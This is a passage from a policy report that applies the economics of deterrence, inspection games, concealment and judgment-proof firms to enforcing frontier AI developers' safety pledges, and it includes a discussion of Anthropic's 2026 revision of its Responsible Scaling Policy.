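A developer may also want to leave a pledge that it intended to keep. In the running example with a $30 billion penalty, suppose the cost of complying rises from $600 million to $900 million because a rival is about to release a better model. Complying now leaves the developer $250 million worse off than it would be without a pledge, and cheating would still leave it $300 million worse off. If it can withdraw the pledge freely, it will. An even heavier penalty would not change that decision, because the penalty applies only to developers that are still bound.

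Withdrawing openly is still better for the public than cheating in secret, because customers, governments and rivals learn that the safeguard is gone and can respond. But if a penalty turns every hidden breach into an open withdrawal, developers become more honest without running any more tests.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the clearest case of a frontier developer rewriting a demanding pledge. That commitment had covered development as well as deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

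The company's main reason was competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. It says the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. In this report's terms, the cost of keeping the pledge, C, depends on whether rivals keep similar pledges.

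Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. The capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Meanwhile, the political climate had turned against regulation.

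Some of the future safeguards might also have been impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the think tank RAND, which describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the future safeguards so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, so it chose to rewrite the pledge instead.

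Anthropic's withdrawal of its old pledge suggests that competition can be enough to make a developer abandon a pledge even when it has little to fear from a penalty. It is not evidence that heavy penalties drive developers away, because Anthropic did not mention fines among its reasons. But a $20 billion penalty would have given the company an even stronger reason to leave before the pledge required it to stop.

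Anthropic's new policy makes its delays depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches their safeguards.

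These promises resemble the strategy of the honest signatories in the race model, who act safely only when their rivals commit to safety too. But those signatories know whether a rival has committed, while Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Secrecy at one company can therefore weaken the pledges of others. Breaches of the new commitments would also be harder to prove, since an investigator would have to show what Anthropic knew or believed about its competitors.

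Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. Anthropic (2026) explained in April that it had always been free to pause when the policy did not require it, and that it would now say so more clearly. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) said the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. That is still a statement of intent, and an outsider could hardly prove that the company had broken it.

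People disagree about whether the February rewrite broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic who replied to the post on the forum LessWrong says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider all AI companies' safety commitments worthless. If customers and governments come to share that view, V will fall for every developer, including those that would have kept their word.

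Anthropic has since slowed down without a binding pledge. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it announced in late November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models. So removing the commitment did not rule out a pause, but Anthropic could have ended this one early without owing a penalty.

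Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legislation to control its pace, and he describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards such legislation. If a law covered every frontier developer, none could opt out by declining to pledge. Penalties could then be heavier without driving developers out of the scheme, although honest developers would still suffer from wrongful penalties.

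## Inspection, concealment and the evidence on certainty against severity

In Becker's model, policy sets the detection probability, p, and a would-be offender takes it as given. When a breach is hidden, p depends on whether an inspector decides the developer is worth investigating and how carefully the developer decides to conceal the breach. The size of the penalty, F, can affect both decisions, so raising it may lower p.

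### A game between developer and inspector

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, makes this objection to the whole economic approach to crime. He argues that the police respond to speeding, whereas rain does not depend on whether people go out, so it is a mistake to analyse the police as if they were the weather. He calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

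Tsebelis replaces Becker's calculation with a game between the police and the public. It needs four assumptions about what the players want, which carry over to a developer and an inspector as follows:

- The developer would rather breach its pledge if nobody inspects.
- The developer would rather comply if somebody does.
- The inspector would rather inspect if the developer has breached.
- The inspector would rather stay away if the developer has complied, because inspections cost money.

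For any fixed pair of choices, one player would do better by switching. If the developer always complied, the inspector would stop inspecting, the developer would start cheating, the inspector would return, and the developer would comply again. In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, each player chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

Suppose that an inspection always uncovers and proves a breach, so that p equals the inspection rate, i. An inspection costs k, and the inspector values a catch at B, for the harm it prevents or the credit it brings. If v is the rate at which the developer breaches, the developer is indifferent when i × F = G, and the inspector is indifferent when v × B = k. Therefore

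i = G/F and v = k/B.

The penalty appears only in the first equation. In the running example, an inspection costs $10 million and a catch is worth $50 million, both invented values. The inspector checks 5% of releases, and the developer cheats on 20% of them. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate and leaves the breach rate at 20%. Tsebelis accepts that a heavier penalty may well reduce offences in the short run, but argues that the police then notice the change and relax, and offences return to their old level.

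| Change | Inspection rate | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% |
| Penalty doubled to $40 billion | 2.5% | 20% |
| Gain from the breach halved | 2.5% | 20% |
| Cost of an inspection halved | 5% | 10% |
| Inspections catch only half of breaches | 10% | 40% |

The last row assumes that inspectors sometimes miss breaches. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out a general inspection game in which an offender may escape even when the inspector looks. The inspector then has to visit twice as often to keep the developer indifferent between complying and cheating. Because each visit is less likely to catch a breach, cheating also has to be more common for a visit to be worthwhile.

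The penalty still has to exceed the gain, or the developer cheats every time. Raising the penalty from $1 million to $2 billion would cut the breach rate from 100% to 20%, but raising it from $2 billion to $20 billion would leave the rate at 20% and only reduce the need for inspections.

### What the inspector gets out of it

The result also depends on the inspector not keeping any of the fine. If it keeps 0.25%, or $50 million of a $20 billion penalty, a catch is worth $100 million to it and the breach rate falls to 10%. With a $40 billion penalty, a catch is worth $150 million and the breach rate falls to about 7%, so heavier penalties again reduce breaches. But the inspector would then also profit from accusing honest developers.

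A heavier penalty could also make catching a breach less attractive for the inspector, because a developer facing a $40 billion penalty will fight harder in court than one facing $20 billion. If that lowers the value of a catch from $50 million to $40 million, the breach rate rises to 25%.

Tsebelis concludes that an authority that wants fewer offences should change the monitoring agency's payoffs instead of the offender's. Bova and colleagues reach a similar view of private AI regulators. A flat payment for each company overseen gives a regulator no incentive to choose good detection tools over useless ones, because the regulator is paid either way. They recommend taking back the payment when the regulator misses a breach, which creates that incentive. In the example here, if missing a breach cost the inspector an extra $50 million on average, the breach rate would fall from 20% to 10%.

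Tsebelis applies his result to regulated industries and says that changes in fines do not affect how firms behave in equilibrium. He argues that the result also holds under weaker assumptions, for example when the players do not know each other's payoffs, or when they switch to whatever worked best last time. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), a published exchange about the game, Bianco objects that the model should have the players meet repeatedly instead of once. That objection has some force for frontier AI, where a regulator would deal with the same few developers for years.

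### Committing to inspect

The penalty loses its effect because the inspector decides each time whether to inspect. If it instead commits to inspecting a random 5.1% of releases, whatever it expects to find, the expected penalty for a breach is $1.02 billion. This is slightly more than the gain, so the developer always complies. If the penalty doubles, the inspector can commit to about 2.6% and the developer still complies, which is the saving that Becker described.

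Tsebelis considers a version in which the police move first and says that it makes no difference. If they choose a rate above the equilibrium one, he argues, the public stops offending and the police then want to cut back. But police who can cut back have not committed themselves. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who really is bound, for example by a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. The inspector commits to the same inspection rate as in the ordinary game, and the other side complies with certainty. (At exactly that rate the offender is indifferent, but the inspector could always tip the balance by inspecting very slightly more.)

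*Recursive Inspection Games* also covers an inspector with a limited number of visits. Suppose the inspector can make one visit over two releases, the developer knows whether the visit has happened, and the penalty is $20 billion. The inspector should visit the first release with a probability of 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Cheating on the first release is then worth about $48 million on average, because the developer has a 95.2% chance of gaining $1 billion and a 4.8% chance of losing $19 billion. Complying is also worth about $48 million, because there is a 4.8% chance that the inspector uses up the only visit on the first release, and the developer can then safely gain $1 billion on the second.

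With commitment, the developer complies as long as an inspection visit remains and cheats at every opportunity after that. A regulator with a fixed annual budget should therefore keep developers from learning that the budget has run out.

A promise to inspect is hard to keep because, when it deters breaches, inspectors find nothing and each $10 million visit looks wasted. A legislature can help by writing the inspection rate into law, and a contract can oblige a developer to pay for audits in advance. The EU Code's expectation that independent evaluators will assess each new frontier model is roughly this kind of commitment. Because it covers every model, a developer hiding a breach can only hope that the evaluators miss it.

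An ongoing relationship between inspector and company can have some of the same effect. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) models an inspector who wants a company both to maintain compliance and to admit any lapse. The inspector does best when visits follow a predictable cycle, which stops while the company is reporting a lapse and paying fines for it. Predictable visits suit safeguards that last for a while once built, such as security around model weights. They are less useful against a skipped test, which the company can time to fall between visits.

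### Inspecting in order to learn

An inspector may also keep looking because it wants information. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models conditions that switch at random between low and high risk, with offences possible only when risk is high. The inspector cannot see which condition holds and finds out only by catching an offender, which it can do only where it looks.

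Che and colleagues compare three kinds of inspector. One ignores past records and sticks to the long-run average. Another uses the records but weighs only the immediate benefit of an inspection. For both, the offence rate settles where the benefit of an inspection equals its cost, and a heavier penalty does not change that rate. In the paper's illustrative example, offenders facing the inspector that ignores records take 75% of their opportunities to offend. Doubling the penalty would halve the monitoring and leave that figure at 75%.

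A more far-sighted inspector also values what it will learn from each check. It keeps checking even when the immediate benefit no longer covers the cost, because conditions may have changed since its last check. Offenders expect this and offend less. A heavier penalty then reduces offences again, even though the inspector has made no promise to inspect.

Surprisingly, using the records without this foresight leads to the same long-run losses in the model as ignoring them, unless some information arrives without inspections, for instance from whistleblowers. Che and colleagues describe how New York City linked its databases to predict which buildings landlords had illegally divided, and the share of inspections that ended in an order to vacate rose from 13% to over 70%. But an inspector who visits only where the data suggest trouble learns nothing about the other places.

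Much of this might not hold with only a handful of frontier developers. In the model, there are many offenders, each too small to affect future monitoring, and they cannot see the inspector's records. When Che and colleagues let offenders see those records, the benefit disappears, because offenders adjust their behaviour to match the inspector's beliefs. A frontier developer knows when inspectors last visited it and what they found, but not what they found at its rivals, so inspectors have reason to keep those results confidential.

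### Paying to hide a breach

Developers can also lower p. They can restrict knowledge of a skipped test to a few people, keep discussions out of writing, or run a token test that produces plausible paperwork. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) adds such efforts to Becker's model. In Malik's version, as summarised in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, the chance of detection rises with the authority's monitoring and falls with the offender's efforts to avoid it. Malik finds that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best, because those efforts use up resources.

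To see the effect in the running example, suppose that spending $100 million on concealment halves p from 5% to 2.5%, and spending $300 million halves it again. In general, spending c million dollars gives

p = 5% × 100/(100 + c).

The developer picks the c that minimises its spending plus the expected penalty.

| Penalty | Spending on concealment | Resulting p | Expected penalty | Average profit from the breach |
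|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $216 million | 1.6% | $316 million | +$468 million |
| $40 billion | $347 million | 1.1% | $447 million | +$206 million |
| $60.5 billion | $450 million | 0.9% | $550 million | 0 |
| $80 billion | $532 million | 0.8% | $632 million | −$165 million |

The break-even penalty has tripled, from $20 billion to $60.5 billion. Doubling the penalty from $20 billion to $40 billion raises the expected penalty by only 41%, because the developer hides the breach better. The heavier penalty makes cheating less profitable, but below the break-even level the developer still cheats and spends hundreds of millions of dollars hiding the breach.

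How strongly concealment responds to the penalty therefore matters. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extends Malik's model to a case in which offenders' efforts to hide and public spending on detection reinforce each other. If offenders' efforts to hide depend more on how often the authority punishes than on how heavily, the maximum fine is always best. But in the same model, a harsher policy can reduce arrests and even increase crime. A fall in proven breaches would then not be evidence that developers were behaving better.

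*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) tested measures against illegal sales of the endangered Pacific hake in a fish market, including one that monitored vendors and penalised those who sold it. Vendors responded by hiding their sales, among other tricks, which the researchers tracked by sending mystery shoppers who posed as customers. An inspector has no equivalent way to check whether a developer has run a test inside its own offices.

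A better remedy is for the pledge to also require a signed log of each test, so that concealment leaves a trace. An inspector who finds no log has found a breach and does not need to prove what happened in the laboratory. To hide the breach, the developer would have to forge the log, which would involve more people, each of whom could report the forgery.

### Changing the breach after an inspector catches it

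Even a developer that has paid a penalty may look for a slightly different way to get the same benefit. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) analyses a game in which the regulator commits to a detection technology. After a sanction, the company can pay to redesign its violation, and the regulator then has to detect the new version from scratch. If sanctions are capped, the game has three possible outcomes: the company complies from the start, does harm until the regulator recognises it and then stops, or keeps redesigning.

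A simplified version of the running example produces all three. Suppose the authority can collect at most $5 billion. A developer that has paid a penalty for skipping a test can then spend $100 million on a diluted test that looks like the real one, and gain another $500 million. This is profitable if the net gain of $400 million exceeds p × $5 billion, so p must be below 8%. If p is between 8% and 20%, the developer skips the test but stops once the authority catches it. Above 20%, it complies from the start.

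If the regulator raises p from 5% to 7%, it catches 40% more breaches but deters none. Jin and colleagues call this congestion and find that partial investment in AI monitoring can cause it. Harm falls only once the investment pushes the regulator past a threshold. That threshold rises if the company uses AI to make redesign cheaper. In the example, cutting the cost of a redesign from $100 million to $50 million raises the threshold from 8% to 9%.

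People still have to review what an AI monitor flags. If reviewers can handle 100 cases a year and one flag in ten is genuine, they will confirm about ten breaches a year, even if the system flags many more cases. Jin and colleagues therefore argue that the rate of false alarms can matter as much as the intensity of detection.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising it as a violation. An inspector might notice that staff ran a dangerous-capability test with an unusually short time limit, but realise only much later that the limit had ensured a reassuring result. If an agency is slow to recognise violations, a company can keep changing its methods faster than the agency learns them. A frontier developer is well placed to do this because it usually knows more about testing its models than any regulator does.

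### Evidence from ordinary crime

In Becker's formula, raising the probability of detection (p) by a fifth deters a risk-neutral developer as much as raising the penalty (F) by a fifth. Research on crime suggests that the two changes do not deter equally.

*Deterrence* (2013), the criminologist Nagin's review for economists, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Studies of changes in police presence, whether from hiring more officers or deploying them differently, consistently find that police deter crime. Studies of lengthening already long prison terms find at most a modest effect. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US government summary of Nagin's work, goes further, calling certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". It adds that even draconian punishment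 deters poorly if criminals see only a slim chance of getting caught, which is roughly the situation with a hidden breach.

*Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017), a review of about twenty years of economic research, finds considerable evidence that crime responds to police and far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions. In separate work on medium to large US cities from 1960 to 2010, Chalfin and McCrary corrected for errors in the counts of police officers and estimated that 10% more police reduces crime, weighted by its cost to victims, by about 5%.

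Tsebelis saw the lack of clear evidence for severity as indirect support for his game. But in his game, making lawful behaviour more rewarding also leaves the offence rate unchanged, whereas Chalfin and McCrary report considerable evidence that crime falls when people have attractive legal work. The weak effect of severity may have simpler causes, such as impatience. An offender who cares little about the distant future will see little difference between a fifteen-year sentence and a twenty-year one.

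Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017) describes two more explanations for why the chance of capture may deter more than the severity of the sanction. Repeat offenders already bear the stigma of a criminal label, so they may react less to a sanction than to the chance of capture. People also tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so if they believe the chance of capture is very low, even a small change in it can affect them greatly.

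These findings carry over only partly to AI developers. A visible patrol can deter a burglar on the spot, but a company that skips a test in private faces nothing similar. The sentencing studies also deal with small changes at the top of the range, such as raising a sentence from fifteen years to twenty, which is very different from raising a fine from $1 million to $20 billion.

### Evidence from companies

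Pollution enforcement provides better evidence about firms. The US Environmental Protection Agency punishes repeat offenders more heavily and designates some plants as high-priority violators. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimated a model of how plants decide to invest in cleaner technology under this system. They calculate that without the escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines, and that keeping damage at its current level would require total fines about six times as high.

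So plants seem to respond to the threat of heavier penalties later, and the way penalties escalate seems to matter as well as their total. These results are calculations from an estimated model, though, and power plants and factories deal with their regulators repeatedly. If each breach had a 5% chance of detection, a developer would commit twenty on average by the time one was proven, so a penalty that becomes serious only at the second proven offence would come far too late.

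Cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to fix prices, resemble hidden breaches more closely because the companies have a strong reason to hide them. Nobody can count the cartels that stay secret, so the share that authorities catch is hard to estimate. But a cartel risks being caught for as long as it lasts. If the chance of getting caught is 15% a year, the chance over five years is about 56%, and the break-even penalty is about 1.8 times the cartel's total gain.

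A skipped safety test leaves investigators much less evidence than a cartel does. A cartel needs several companies, any of which may confess, and they have to keep meeting and coordinating for years. Its customers can also see prices rising. A skipped test involves one company and may be over in a week. But a long-running breach, such as secretly using a model that the developer had promised to shut down, gives investigators a new chance to detect it every year.

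### Whether companies care more about severity

Frontier developers plausibly respond to heavy penalties more than burglars do. They employ lawyers and finance staff whose job includes estimating legal exposure, so they are more likely to know what the penalty is. A fine also reduces a company's value as soon as investors expect it, whereas the extra years of a longer prison sentence come only at its end. And fines for companies often start so far below the gain from a violation that they can rise a lot before extra severity stops helping.

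Some of the same features could weaken the deterrent effect of rare, heavy penalties. A company that calculates carefully will not exaggerate a 5% risk as a nervous individual might. Managers may also expect to leave with their bonuses before anybody discovers the breach, and shareholders would bear most of the fine.

In *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance*, Baris, Gupta and Araral (2025) ask why many firms comply even though inspections are rare and fines are small. They attribute this partly to habit, since firms that have started complying tend to continue. But the memory of an inspection fades, and cheap, cursory audits leave the rules under-enforced. Baris and colleagues find that when regulators are short of capacity and firms can game detection, improving inspections deters more than making them more frequent or raising fines. Similarly, in the inspection game, raising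 the chance that a visit catches a breach from 50% to 100% halves the breach rate.

With so few frontier developers, a regulator would struggle to find out which view is right. Suppose six developers each release four models a year and cheat on 20% of them. They would commit about five breaches a year, and with a 5% chance of detecting each one, the regulator would prove a breach roughly every four years. If it went several years without proving one, it could hardly tell whether the penalty had stopped the cheating or had no effect.

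## Developers that cannot pay the penalty

A developer that owns $10 billion cannot pay a $20 billion penalty. Economists call a person or company judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay a penalty in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this weakens deterrence. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would take everything. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because it has only $100 million at stake.

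Suppose an authority could collect at most $10 billion from the developer in the running example. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most $500 million, even if the legal penalty is $20 billion or $1 trillion. Skipping the test saves the developer $1 billion, so it still gains at least $500 million on average. Deterring it would require a detection probability p of at least 10%, or 50% if the authority could collect only $2 billion.

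A heavier penalty can make up for a low chance of detection only if the offender can pay it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that the economic literature used "disappearing defendant" (an offender who escapes detection) and "judgment proof injurer" (one who cannot pay) as synonyms, and propose separating them. Both problems arise when a developer short of money hides a breach.

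Shavell finds that a shortage of assets matters less when the law penalises only those who fall below a standard of care. Suppose a safety test cuts the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, and the developer has $10 billion to lose. If it must pay for any disaster, the test saves it $50 million on average. If it must pay only when it skipped the test, running the test saves it the full $100 million it would otherwise expect to pay. A test costing $70 million is therefore worth running only under the second rule. Safety pledges set such a standard, which helps, but $100 million is still small compared with a gain of $1 billion.

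### From valuation to money a court can collect

The best-known figure for a start-up is usually its valuation, the price of its latest shares multiplied by the number of shares. Nobody has paid that sum into the company. Its cash is a much smaller amount, and part of that cash may already belong, in effect, to lenders and suppliers. These invented figures compare a stand-alone start-up with a large company that has an AI division:

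| | Start-up | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $200 billion | $2 trillion |
| Cash | $25 billion | $100 billion |
| Owed to lenders and suppliers | $15 billion | $40 billion |
| Cash left for a penalty | $10 billion | $60 billion |

The large company could pay a $20 billion penalty from its cash. The start-up would be $10 billion short, but it wouldn't necessarily be judgment-proof, because it could sell new shares if investors still believed in the business. After the penalty and the share sale it would be worth about $190 billion, so the existing owners would give up roughly 5% of the company to raise the missing $10 billion.

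But a proved breach can destroy the valuation just when the company needs it. If the authority orders the untested model off the market, customers and researchers leave, and investors may refuse to put in another $10 billion. An authority that wants to be sure of collecting the penalty should therefore assume that the start-up can pay an amount closer to its cash than to its valuation.

Some assets are also hard to seize. A start-up may rent its computing power, and its staff can resign. Its most valuable asset may be its model weights, but an authority would struggle to justify selling a model after penalising the company for failing to test it.

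Large claims shrink in bankruptcy. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) lists three clean-up claims that the US Environmental Protection Agency made against companies that filed for bankruptcy: $4.8 billion against Lyondell, $3.6 billion against Asarco and $2.1 billion against Chemtura. The agency recovered a fraction of each.

OpenAI and Anthropic are standalone companies, while Google develops AI inside a much larger business. How their ability to pay compares therefore depends on which legal entity owes the penalty. If the large company in the table makes the pledge itself, it could pay $60 billion. If a subsidiary with $3 billion makes it, the authority may be able to collect only $3 billion, because the law generally protects a parent company from its subsidiary's debts. The pledge should therefore name the parent, which is both the most useful protection here and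 the easiest.

### Little to lose and much to win

A race puts developers under pressure to spend what they have, and some may come close to failure. Suppose a developer has $2 billion left and a 50% chance of going bankrupt before any penalty could arrive. If the probability of detection, p, is 5%, the expected penalty is at most $50 million, so even a modest gain would make cheating worthwhile. If skipping the test also improves the developer's chance of survival, it has even more reason to cheat. Once the developer is insolvent, a penalty mostly takes money from its other creditors, who weren't responsible for the breach.

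In an essay for Noema, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, makes a similar point about the size of a disaster. He argues that once compensation would bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm might be.

The prize can also be larger than everything the developer owns. Suppose winning the race is worth $500 billion, and skipping tests raises a developer's chance of winning from 20% to 22%. The developer then gains $10 billion on average by skipping them. If the authority can collect only $10 billion, the developer is no worse off for cheating, even if it is certain to be caught.

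An authority that waits until the race is over could collect more, since a winner would have $510 billion and a loser would still have $10 billion. If it took everything in either case, it would collect $120 billion on average from the cheats it caught, and a p of about 8.3% would be enough. But that requires confiscating the winner's entire fortune, and it assumes that a court can seize the prize. A lead in AI research or influence over a government would be much harder to take away.

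Delay weakens a penalty even when the developer remains solvent. If the developer requires a 15% annual return on its money, a $20 billion penalty due in five years deters it about as much as a $10 billion penalty due today. The break-even penalty in the running example therefore doubles to about $40 billion. Charging interest from the date of the breach would correct this, as long as the developer can still pay when the penalty is due.

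### Evidence from polluters and oil drillers

Akey and Appel tested the plausible idea that companies behave worse when they cannot lose more than they own, using a 1998 US Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, as a natural experiment. Before the decision, some federal courts made parent companies pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's toxic site if the parent controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. The Supreme Court rejected those tests and held that a parent had to pay only if it had operated the polluting plant itself or had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud.

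Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where the decision gave parent companies new protection with plants in regions where parents already had it. They used records from 1994 to 2003 covering 6,953 parents, and compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the decision, the newly protected plants released about 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others.

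The extra pollution does not seem to have come from higher production, since neither output nor employment changed detectably. Instead, changes to equipment and production processes to reduce pollution fell by 15–17%. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in weaker financial health and from parent companies that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. It was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rewarded risk.

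The 5–9% effect is modest, but it probably understates what would happen if a company close to failure faced no other check. Other environmental laws still applied to these plants, and the decision changed only who paid if a subsidiary went bankrupt. The plants also reported their own emissions, although the agency audits the figures and false reports can bring penalties.

Texas provides evidence from the opposite change, which made companies answer for more of the damage. A 2001 law required oil and gas producers to post bonds or buy insurance against environmental costs that they might otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered introduction to study its effects. The rule first applied to each producer when its annual licence came up for renewal, in a month assigned by the state between March 2002 and February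 2003.

Boomhower's *Online Appendix* gives the main estimates and several checks on them:

| Outcome | Change after the rule |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry that year | Up about 5–7 percentage points |
| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% |
| Abandoned, unplugged wells per lease among departing producers | Down 65% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down about 25% |
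| Well blowouts per active rig | Down 69%, or 51% compared with Louisiana |

About 28% of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry in 2002, up from 16.5% the year before, while the share of the largest fifth that left stayed at about 7%. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Boomhower finds that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

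The evidence for the fall in blowouts is weaker than the rest because it comes from comparing whole states over time instead of individual producers. Still, the pattern across the measures is hard to explain unless bankruptcy had been protecting careless companies. Unlike a skipped safety test, though, an abandoned well is visible to anyone, and an insurer can look up a driller's record.

### Compulsory insurance

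A developer that lacks the money to pay a full penalty has little reason to insure against all of it. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that other people would otherwise have borne. The law can make insurance compulsory, so that the developer's premium reflects the full penalty and the money is available to pay it.

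In Shavell's model, compulsory insurance leads companies to take the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful they are and set premiums accordingly. If insurers cannot see this care, companies take none, because it would not lower their premiums. A utility with $200 million to lose might skip inspections and staff training once it had a $1 billion policy.

An insurer would struggle to detect a hidden breach. In the running example, an ordinary policy would therefore make things worse, because the developer would keep the $1 billion gain while the insurer paid the $20 billion penalty. Insurers would need the right to inspect test logs and talk to staff before each release. They would have good reason to use it, since each breach would cost them $1 billion on average, far more than the $10 million assumed earlier for an inspection.

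An insurer pays only if somebody proves the breach, so one that discovers a skipped test after the model is on sale saves money by keeping quiet. A compulsory insurance scheme would therefore have to require insurers to report what they find. US courts may also refuse to enforce insurance for conduct that violates public policy, Shavell notes, and deliberately breaking a safety pledge is an obvious candidate. Insurance may be better suited to compensating victims than to paying fines.

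Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that the requirement may also exclude some companies that have few assets but should be allowed to operate. In 2003, supporters of a Texas bill to soften the state's rules complained that many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization.

### Money lodged in advance

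The simplest way to ensure that a developer can pay is to take the money in advance. A developer could deposit $20 billion with an independent body when it makes its pledge, and get it back if no breach is discovered within a set period. The money would still be available if the company went bankrupt, and no one would have to collect it after a breach.

The difficulty with a deposit is its cost. If the developer could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money and the account pays 5%, depositing $20 billion costs it $1 billion a year. In the earlier example, the pledge was worth only $200 million more to the developer than it cost to keep, so an honest developer would refuse to join. A shorter deposit would cost less, but if a breach can stay hidden for three years, the deposit has to last at least that long.

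Governments tend to respond to such costs by setting bonds too low. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a US budget watchdog, reports that bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land averaged $3,873 per well in 2023, about 5% of the estimated clean-up cost of $71,000. Minimum bond amounts have since risen.

Some regulators have accepted a company's own promise as security instead of money. The Texas Observer's *Mine Games* recounts how Texas let the mining company Luminant guarantee a $1.1 billion clean-up this way. When Luminant's parent neared bankruptcy in 2014, regulators had to rush to secure a share of the assets. They eventually succeeded, but such a guarantee loses value as the company nears bankruptcy, which is when the regulator is most likely to need it. A start-up that offered its own shares as security would create the same problem.

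Requiring a minimum level of assets avoids tying up cash, but it is blunt. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but causes expected losses of only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would shut out an owner willing and able to pay the $100,000. In frontier AI, a $20 billion minimum would favour the largest technology companies regardless of how well they kept their promises.

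### Parents, investors and executives

If a developer cannot pay, the law can extend liability to others who had influence over it. Shavell argues that this reduces risk when they have assets of their own and can control what the developer does. A parent company usually meets both conditions. Pollution rose after the Bestfoods decision removed part of parent companies' liability, which suggests that this liability matters.

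Investors are a harder case because one that appoints directors might be able to insist on an audit, but one with 0.1% of the shares cannot. Making every shareholder liable would also make it much more expensive for start-ups to raise money. A narrower rule could cover investors with a controlling stake, or those who received large payouts between the breach and its discovery.

Companies may respond by moving the risk instead of reducing it. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) describes a study of wells in California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania. Large companies transferred low-value wells to companies with fewer wells and lower profits, and these transfers were associated with greater environmental risks. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* describes research into whether such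 transfers cut costs or cut corners, and they may do both. A large AI developer could similarly leave its riskiest training to a poorly funded partner and buy access to the resulting model.

Clawback takes back pay that executives have already received, so it can recover money that has left the company. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* uses the oil company Weatherly as an example of how environmental liabilities go unaddressed when a company fails. Texas had more than 6,000 orphan wells, which have no solvent owner to plug them, and the state regulator expected the clean-up to cost more than $300 million. If executives of a failed company had to return some of their pay, that money could help fund this kind of clean-up.

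Like a fine, a clawback must be very large to deter a breach that is rarely detected. Suppose an executive earns a $50 million bonus because skipping a test brought the release forward. If p is 5%, the expected loss from a clawback of that bonus is $2.5 million, which leaves an expected gain of $47.5 million from cheating. The executive would have to stand to lose $1 billion for cheating to only break even. A few founders own shares worth that much, but most managers do not. It may be more effective to stop rewarding the risk, for example by not tying bonuses to release dates. Akey and Appel's finding on executive pay is consistent with this.

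People can be imprisoned even if they have no money to pay a fine. Shavell therefore suggests criminal penalties for people who would take too little care if they had only their assets to lose, though he notes that such penalties burden society. Criminal penalties would also apply to managers who expect to leave before the company pays.

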